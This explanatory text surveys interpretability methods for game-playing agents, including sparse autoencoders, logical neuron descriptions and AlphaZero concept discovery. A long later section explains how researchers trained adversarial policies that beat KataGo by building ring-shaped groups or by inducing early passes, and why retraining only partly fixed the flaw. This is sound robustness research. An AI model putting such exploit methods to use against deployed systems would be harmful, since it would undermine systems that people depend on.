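In the Mini PacMan study, the researchers had to guess which concepts the agent used before they could probe for them, and they probably guessed slightly wrong. Every probe-based method has this weakness, because a probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined. If the cause of a flaw isn't one of those concepts, the probes may all work well and still not explain the flaw.

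Two earlier examples involve flaws caused by concepts that people would be unlikely to name. The invented agent with the wrong concept guards its first row only while the enemy has a queen. A chess teacher listing concepts about back-rank mates would include escape squares and guarding rooks, but probably not a rule that no good player follows. Similarly, hardly anyone would have thought to probe Leela Zero for a defending stone along a certain diagonal, which channel 118 seems to register.

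A longer list of concepts helps only up to a point, because an agent may depend on a combination of them. A hundred yes-or-no concepts form 4,950 pairs, before counting larger combinations.

Researchers therefore also look for patterns in the activations without using labels, and then try to work out what the patterns mean. McGrath and colleagues did this on a small scale in AlphaZero with matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. People could interpret several of the patterns. Other researchers have used the same technique on agents that play the video game CoinRun.

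### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer can represent more ideas than it has activations by spreading each idea over many activations. Each activation then helps represent many ideas and has no clear meaning by itself. Researchers call this superposition, and it works because only a few of the ideas apply to any one position. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given position.

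Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the simplest form:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the hidden activations h by a weight matrix W_e and adds the biases b_e. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which gives the list of features f. The second line, the decoder, reconstructs the activations approximately from the features. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the feature values. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the features. The second term is a penalty that favours solutions with few active features, as in the sparse probes for AlphaZero.

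Take a layer with only two activations and an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). In one position the activations are (3, 4), and the encoder computes

feature 1 = ReLU(3 − 4) = 0

feature 2 = ReLU(−3 + 4 − 1) = 0

feature 3 = ReLU(0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2) = 4.8

With a decoder bias of zero, the restored activations are 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the loss is 0.52. Setting the first two features to 3 and 4 would restore the activations perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.7. The single feature therefore gives a lower loss, but only because of the penalty. All three directions have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the features.

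A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features for each input, setting the rest to zero (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

A feature is only a number, and it comes out of training without a name. To interpret one, people usually collect the inputs on which it is largest and look for something those inputs have in common. If they can state this as a rule, they can test it like any other concept.

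*Chessformer* (2026) applies a close relative of this method, a transcoder, to a chess network called Maia-3. A transcoder uses the activations at one point in a network to reproduce the output of a later computation. This one has 8,192 features. The network handles each square separately, so researchers can see which square a feature is active on. *Chessformer* annotates the first 20 features from each layer and describes the features as highly interpretable. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this is a fairer sample than a selection of the best cases, but the judgement is still based on the boards where each feature is most active.

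### Comparing better and worse lines of play

Nothing in an ordinary sparse autoencoder's training favours features that matter for choosing a move, so many of its features may just record where the pieces stand. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which follows sparse features through a chess network, makes this point about earlier work. Poupart tried to separate such features from those connected with plans, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

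The method starts from one position and takes two continuations from the program's tree search, one that the search prefers and one that it rates lower. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position in one of the continuations. It has two groups of features. The c-features should capture what the two continuations share, and the d-features what distinguishes them. An extra term in the loss enforces this:

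contrast = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus sign marks the better continuation and the minus sign the worse one. The first part penalises any difference between the two continuations' c-features. In the second part, ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of d-features feature by feature, so a d-feature that is 2 in the better continuation and 3 in the worse one adds 6 to the loss, while one that is zero in either adds nothing. A further term rewards d-features that let a linear probe tell the better continuation from the worse.

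The features only weakly separated better continuations from worse ones. On unseen examples, a probe for the better continuation had an F1 score of 0.57 with the d-features, 0.54 with the c-features and 0.58 with both. With equal numbers of better and worse examples, random guessing would score about 0.5. Poupart writes that the c-features did better, but the results table shows the opposite. Many features were also of little use, since 153 of the c-features were active less than 0.1% of the time and 119 of the d-features were active more than 10% of the time.

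Poupart illustrates two of the more promising features, one apparently linked to the safety of pieces and one to threats by a rook. In one position, the first feature is active on the king, on a traditionally safe square for the king, and along the path between the two. But Poupart chose both the features and the boards by hand, and did not intervene on the features to test whether Leela's moves depend on them. These interpretations are hypotheses about Leela's plans, and the probe scores give little reason to think the features capture much of what makes one plan better than another.

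### A game with a known answer

Chess has no answer key that lists the features a network should have. The Game of Hidden Rules comes closer to having one, and Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to check what an autoencoder finds. The agent sees a board with nine coloured shapes and puts them, one at a time, into four buckets. A hidden rule determines whether the game accepts each move, and the agent should clear the board with as few rejected moves as possible. There are two possible rules:

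| Shape | Correct bucket under rule 1 | Correct bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The game picks one of the two rules for each episode without telling the agent which. Because the rules differ for every shape, the agent can find out by following either one on its first move. If the game accepts the move, the agent can keep using that rule, and if not, it should switch to the other. Even a perfect agent will therefore make one mistake in about half of the episodes.

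The agent is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its input includes up to eight earlier rounds and their outcomes. It first learned to imitate a script's successful moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, it behaves as hoped, trying one rule first and switching after a rejection.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on the activations at the points where the agent chooses an object and a bucket. For each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle" or "the agent chose bucket 2", they selected the features whose activity predicted it with a precision of at least 80%. Whenever a bucket concept was present, at least one selected feature was active. For shape concepts, this was true in 78.5% of cases.

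These figures are less impressive than they look, because the features make different mistakes. Suppose ten features are all active on the same 80 decisions where the concept is present, and each is also active on ten decisions where the concept is absent, a different ten for each feature. Each feature has a precision of 80/90, or 89%. But there are 180 decisions on which at least one feature is active, and the concept is present in only 80 of them, so the pooled precision is 44%. In the study, pooled precision was 72.2% for shapes and 51.3% for buckets.

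Some individual features were more informative. One was active mostly at the start of episodes, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. About half of these moves succeeded, as expected if the agent was guessing that rule 2 applied. Another was active when the agent put a square into bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct.

The study could have made more use of the answer key. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the agent's own action, and the autoencoder's training rewarded features for predicting that action, so it is unsurprising that the features capture them. The reported scores don't cover the more interesting concept, "rule 1 applies in this episode". A feature that becomes active once the first move's outcome reveals the rule, and stays active whatever shape comes next, would be better evidence. If switching that feature off made the agent sort by the other rule,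 that would also suggest that the agent uses the feature.

### Describing single neurons with logical formulas

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without an autoencoder. They describe each neuron, that is, each single activation, with a logical formula. People first write simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17". A computer then searches for the combination of these concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that is true in the states where the neuron is positive and false elsewhere. It grades the match by the Jaccard similarity:

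J = (states where the neuron is positive and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

If a neuron is positive in 100 states, a formula is true in 90, and both hold in 80, the similarity is 80 / (100 + 90 − 80), or about 0.73. There are too many formulas to test, so the search keeps only the ten best at each length and builds longer ones from those, up to five parts. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 states per game.

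One of the games was blackjack, where the player tries to beat the dealer without going over 21 and decides whether to take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). Three neurons in the second hidden layer had the following descriptions. The last two columns give the weights from each neuron to the estimated values of the two actions.

| Neuron | Best formula | Similarity | Weight for stick | Weight for hit |
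|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |

When active, neuron 28 raises the value of sticking more than the value of hitting, which makes sense for a high total. The other two neurons lower the value of sticking more than the value of hitting, which also agrees with ordinary blackjack strategy.

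The program assembled "17 to 21" from five separate totals without being told that 17 is an important boundary. This could help with diagnosis. If the best formula for such a neuron had been "14 to 21", that might explain why an agent stops too early. But the search can only combine existing concepts, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge someone still has to write by hand. A high similarity can also be trivial. Another neuron matched "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" at 0.89, but that formula is true for most hands, so a neuron that is nearly always positive would also match it well.

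To test the descriptions, the researchers changed the state of the game. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 was active and the agent took no more cards. When they changed the total to 14, the neuron became inactive and the agent took a card. This confirms that the neuron responds to the total. It doesn't show that the neuron caused the agent to change its action, because any competent blackjack agent would take a card on 14 against a 9, whichever neurons it used. A better test would keep the total at 20 and switch off neuron 28.

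### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that corresponds to a direction in the activations and helps with a task. This definition is looser than the one used so far, because nobody needs to be able to put the concept into words.

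They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice in such a position may depend on something it learned late in training. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search rated lower. They then looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

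minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the better line, and z_t⁻ is the same for the worse line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every point in the better line as at the same point in the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. Since the problem is convex, a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so a working version has to require some minimum gap in the concept's strength between the two lines.

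Suppose a layer has two activations. Over two steps, they are (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the better line and (1, 1) and (1, 2) in the worse one. If the better line's dot product with v must exceed the worse line's by at least 1 at each step, the solution is v = (1, 0). The dot products are then 2 and 1 at the first step, and 3 and 1 at the second. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute values meets the requirement. The concept therefore depends only on the first activation.

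A real layer has thousands of activations, so a great many vectors fit just two lines. Schut and colleagues narrowed these down by adding worse lines that branch off one or more moves later. They also allowed for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, by reversing the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

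The search for unnamed concepts covered two of AlphaZero's later layers, where its own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The bare board descriptions spanned almost the same number of directions for both, with 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

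**Teachability.** Most of the vectors described something trivial or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they collected other positions that met the same constraints, called prototypes. They looked for a "student", the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

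After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student's play on the test positions matched that of AlphaZero versions that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 further steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions, so part of the benefit seems to come from prototypes being instructive in general rather than from one specific concept.

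**Novelty.** For the second filter, the researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the activations, using first human games and then AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

The second filter kept a vector only if this value was positive for every number of directions used, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

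The teachability test could also help diagnose a missing concept, since it checks whether supplying the concept improves play. But like other retraining, it may change more than that concept.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held a world championship title, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in each of four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

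| Grandmaster | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. This detour prepares a queen sacrifice, although it appears to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved there. In another puzzle for the same concept,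 AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural".

The study gives good evidence that AlphaZero finds plans that world champions overlook, and some evidence that the champions can learn to find more of them from a few examples. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make this gain very unlikely to be due to chance, but that standard error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, the results vary enough between concepts to give a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The champions probably did improve, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

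The cause of the gain is less clear. Unlike the students, the grandmasters had no control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so they may have improved only because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players of this level already look for unobvious ideas. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier. Only one person studied each concept, with four puzzles before and four after, so the effect of the concept's difficulty cannot be separated from that of the player's skill.

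Showing that these are concepts unknown to people is even harder. The novelty filter compares directions in AlphaZero's activations, so it may pick out unusual positions as well as unfamiliar ideas. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar, and only the combination seems new. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what their two example puzzles have in common. Interventions in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, showed that the directions do affect AlphaZero's moves. But a diagnosis would require checking whether AlphaZero correctly applies the rule behind a direction, and nobody can check that until someone can state the rule.

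### Features that change from run to run

A more basic objection is that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to break up the activations, but does not give a complete list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

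The share of features that are stable across runs depends heavily on the sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at one setting, about 56% at a second and almost none at a third. At the first setting, researchers could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur, so an investigator would not have to train several autoencoders to find out.

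Unstable features can still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output, while each unstable feature matters little by itself. As a group, however, unstable features often cover the same small region of the activations in every run. Suppose a network represents something in a plane. One autoencoder may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The two pairs have no direction in common, but both can describe every point in the plane.

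A feature found in a single autoencoder training run is weak evidence that the agent has a corresponding concept. If an agent's blunders seem to come from one feature, and a second autoencoder contains nothing like it, the investigator may have to consider a group of features together. The evidence on stability comes mostly from language models, so features may recur across runs at different rates for agents that play games.

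### Names that fit the examples and fail elsewhere

People name a feature after seeing where it is active, but a handful of boards nearly always have several things in common, so a plausible name may describe the wrong one. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, measured how often plausible descriptions fail for this reason. They gave language models four positions that arose from a good move and four from a weaker one, and asked for a rule, written as a short program, that separates the two groups. They then tested each rule on new positions, including "nearby negatives", which follow the good line until a later mistake loses the advantage. They did not look inside any chess network.

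The rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two groups perfectly but also held for a nearby position where the advantage had disappeared. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of new position. Across eight language models, the average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. When the models instead chose from a library of rules that they had already tested on 200,000 positions, their averages rose to between 17% and 30%, which is still low.

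People may not be much better at spotting a bad rule. Fifteen titled chess players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one with the higher score in 61% of 232 choices. With so few players, that is barely distinguishable from chance. They did better on the questions where they all agreed.

The remedy is to fix a feature's name, then test it on positions that weren't used to choose it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots. It keeps only names that still hold in new episodes and uses those features to explain failures, such as a gripper closing before it reaches a bowl. In chess, the test would be stricter if it included similar positions where the name doesn't apply, and small board edits of the kind that can expose a misleading probe.

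### Whether autoencoders are better at discovery than at testing

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with the standard tests used to compare sparse autoencoders for language models. Two of the tests failed badly. One removes the features most closely tied to a concept and checks whether this damages a probe for that concept more than probes for other concepts. The other removes the features tied to a misleading cue and checks whether a biased probe becomes less biased. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. These two tests are also the closest to what a repair requires, which is changing one concept without affecting the others.

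The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only 7 of 34 measures showed reliable differences between them. On several measures, a different autoencoder scored best for each of the three random starts. Among the tests that measure more than how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, the most reliable uses 113 sets of labelled examples, while the standard version of that test uses five.

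Autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations on language models. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers given an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers given the original activations, which is expected because the features contain at most the information in the activations and usually less. In the other, asking a language model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

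Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the researchers knew the concept in advance. An autoencoder adds little in such cases, because researchers can train a probe for the concept directly. It is more useful for finding out which concepts matter, because it supplies thousands of candidates to search through, which a probe cannot do. One of their examples is finding out which ideas in news headlines predict readers' interest.

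This is a good answer to the complaint that autoencoders lose to linear probes, though it does not make the features more stable or the names more accurate. When diagnosing agents, it makes sense to use autoencoders to find candidate concepts and other methods to test them. For the agent that guards its first row only against queens, an investigator could compare the features that are active when it guards the row with those that are active when it leaves. One of them might be active whenever the enemy has a queen. Since "the enemy has a queen" has an exact definition, the investigator can then test the idea without the autoencoder, using the trapped queen from the earlier example. If no such feature turns up, the agent may still depend on the queen, because the autoencoder may have split the concept among several features or missed it.

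## Positions an agent misreads, from Go to grid worlds

In the best-known misreading by a game-playing agent, the Go program KataGo treats ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when they are close to capture, and loses them. Researchers found the flaw without a probe or an autoencoder, by training an opponent to beat KataGo. There are still only hypotheses about what goes wrong inside the network.

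### Groups, liberties and the ring

Ladders in Go depend on the rule that a group of stones stays on the board only while it touches an empty point. A group is made up of stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board, and the empty points it touches are its liberties. In the middle of the board, a single stone has four liberties and two stones side by side have six.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Without two eyes, a group under attack may have to capture its attackers before they capture it, and the outcome depends on how many liberties each group has. Suppose a black and a white group are trying to capture each other and share no liberties. If each has four and Black moves first, Black wins by one move. If the black group has only three, Black loses even when moving first.

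In the attack on KataGo, the attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could win this race and save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, because the attacker opened badly. The attacker started the small group at move 20, and from move 74 it spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture,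 often until one move before.

### Found by training an opponent

The researchers did not know that Go programs had trouble with rings until their attacker exploited this weakness. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played an early, weak version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

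The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again, and the second attacker learned to build rings. It used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. On a public Go server it ranked as a beginner, so it does not win by playing well. These are its results against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat, without the hand-written rule:

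| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps only slowly because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond the lines searched, the network makes the same mistake in evaluating all those positions. The attacker's development fits this explanation. Its early traps were only a move or two from capture and failed against KataGo with search, while the ones that worked were usually at least three moves away.

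Inspecting the network first would probably not have revealed the flaw. The researchers had no reason to probe for rings, and ordinary games would have included few examples for training an autoencoder. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand contains a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons.

### Comparing a ring with a broken ring

Once the flaw was known, the researchers looked for traces of it in KataGo's activations. They made three pairs of boards that differed by the colour of one or two stones, or by one stone's position. One board in each pair had a complete ring and the other did not. The change did not affect the fate of any group or the best next moves, and it shifted the score by at most a point. For two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself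 causes the error, because a sound evaluation would hardly have changed.

The researchers ran nine versions of KataGo's network on such boards, without search. The two most recent had received extra training on ring positions. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11, and the two retrained versions began to differ clearly from the rest around layer 21. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the attacked version and the latest retrained one.

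The same channels stood out when the researchers compared a complete ring with a broken one in the version under attack. The difference was smaller when the ring was safe. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the altered stone did not affect it, these channels showed nothing unusual.

These channels may be responding only to the consequences of the error, rather than to the ring itself. If KataGo rates one board as won and the other as lost, any channel that helps to represent who is winning will differ between them. The sign of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, which is consistent with such a channel. The researchers suggest that layer 26 is probably not the root of the problem, since differences appear earlier. Copying these channels from the broken ring to the complete one would be a more informative test. If that corrected KataGo's evaluation, it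 would show that the error passes through these channels, though not where it starts.

### Counting the same liberty twice

In early 2023, Wu proposed an explanation in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network would have to pass running totals from stone to stone:

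incoming total = neighbour's incoming total + neighbour's own liberties

Each stone would receive one such total from each direction along the group and add its own liberties.

In a row of 12 stones with six liberties that each touch only one stone, the totals from a stone's two sides and its own liberties add up to six after enough layers. The sum stays at six because nothing more comes in from the ends of the row. If the 12 stones form a ring instead, again with six liberties, the clockwise and counterclockwise totals have each gone all the way round and reached six after 12 layers. A stone with no liberties of its own would then count 12 liberties, and after 24 layers it would count 24.

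An agent that overcounts its liberties would have no reason to hurry in a capturing race that it was about to lose. To avoid the error, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and would rarely matter in ordinary games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and compact enough for the network to learn as shapes.

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. KataGo's error disappeared when the edit broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, while moving the ring's liberties inside or outside made no difference. Wu also tried positions by hand on three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all badly misjudged rings. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that convolutional networks are trained on too few rings to learn a correct method, but said the details could be wrong.

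*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input, computed by a conventional algorithm that counts rings correctly. The developer added them because Go programs sometimes missed captures that were one move away. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the network does not use these counts for rings, or if they help only when a group is almost out of liberties. The second possibility would fit the games, in which KataGo's estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

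The network might also be overcounting eyes. According to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the study of ladders in Leela Zero, this error should have different effects from overcounting liberties. Groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe, so a network that counted too many eyes would rate the group as safe regardless of its surroundings. The value of extra liberties depends on the position, so the mistakes of a network that overcounted them should vary more. An investigator could test this by varying the stones around the same ring.

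To confirm Wu's mechanism, someone would first have to find liberty counts in KataGo's activations and check that they are accurate for rows and branching groups. For rings, the count should be too high and grow from layer to layer, with the largest errors on boards where KataGo fails to defend. Lowering the count to its true value should make KataGo save the ring, and changing other activations by the same amount should not.

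As of 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. In the discussion where Wu set out the idea, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero wrote that one group had looked into liberty counting but "didn't get very far". The positions KataGo misjudges are therefore known, but the concept it misreads in them can only be guessed. KataGo may instead lack a concept, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the programs as failing to represent ring shapes at all.

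### Three attempts at repair

**Training on ring positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. The developer chose many of these positions by hand to show the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. The share of games later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won about 6% of games against KataGo without search and lost all 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move.

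But the researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker had changed the position and surroundings of the ring. Its win rate against the unrepaired version fell from 97% to 56%. Retraining KataGo had apparently removed some forms of the weakness and left others.

The developer added more positions in February 2024, with the same result. One new attacker exposed a different flaw by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from capturing back. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so the network again made a mistake despite having relevant information. Extra search helped much more against this attack than against rings.

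*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* trained a KataGo network and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the defence phases, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, the network usually learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Each new attacker then won with another ring, often one that differed mainly in the shape of the small group inside. People find these differences unimportant and can defend against every version in the same way.

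The repair also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired KataGo won 66% of its games against the final network.

The researchers also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. This program should have done better if rings fooled KataGo only because totals had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Yet a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at twice that many visits.

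The main results are as follows. Unless the table states otherwise, the attacker had trained further against the repaired network.

| Network | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
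| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differed in how they were trained and for how long, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo got worse. The repeated training helped somewhat, since the attacker from outside the rounds won only 4% of games once the network had 4,096 visits.

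### What the repairs rule out

The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program with 512 visits, without having trained against it. This attacker loses to amateurs, so even that low rate is higher than expected. The same study mentions a hybrid of the two designs that resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network did, so the design may still affect how severe the flaw is.

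Double counting is harder to rule out. A transformer doesn't have to pass totals from stone to stone, but training could still lead it to, because this method works on nearly every group it encounters. The two kinds of network could also fail for different reasons. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer could be better or worse.

The rarity of rings in training cannot be the whole explanation either, because the network that went through nine rounds encountered rings constantly, learned to handle those, and still lost to new ones. Perhaps it had seen too little variety, or perhaps it learned to recognise particular dangerous shapes but not to judge in general whether a ring is safe. More examples of the same sort would be a poor remedy only in the second case, and win rates alone cannot show which case applies. An investigator could check whether the network encodes a ring's safety correctly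 for familiar shapes and incorrectly for new ones.

The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, where both sides have the same weaknesses. This is plausible, but all the programs in their experiments learned by self-play. Testing it would require a strong program trained another way.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest official KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and there seem to be no comparable attack results for the networks of 2025 and 2026. KataGo has kept improving, according to its official training page, and its strongest reliably rated network in mid-2026 was a large one trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. However, the ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all of the networks share.

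KataGo has also released transformer-based networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Given the vision transformer's losses, there is little reason to expect the new design alone to fix the flaw. An undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

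In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a deciding game in which Shin avoided fights and held on to safe territory, so the match gives no information about rings.

### A language model's map of a grid

In the Go research, small edits to the board show clearly what triggers the mistake, but nobody has decoded the supposedly wrong count from the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded an agent's internal map of its surroundings and measured how many of its wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate.

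The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. It received the rules and the grid as text and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The study describes no training on these grids, so unlike KataGo, the agent had not learned the task through reinforcement learning. Its mistakes may come from a general difficulty reading grids as text.

The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from no inner walls to a full maze. The agent always received the entire grid. On average, 97.3% of its moves on the smallest grids followed a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest grids and 66.6% in the mazes.

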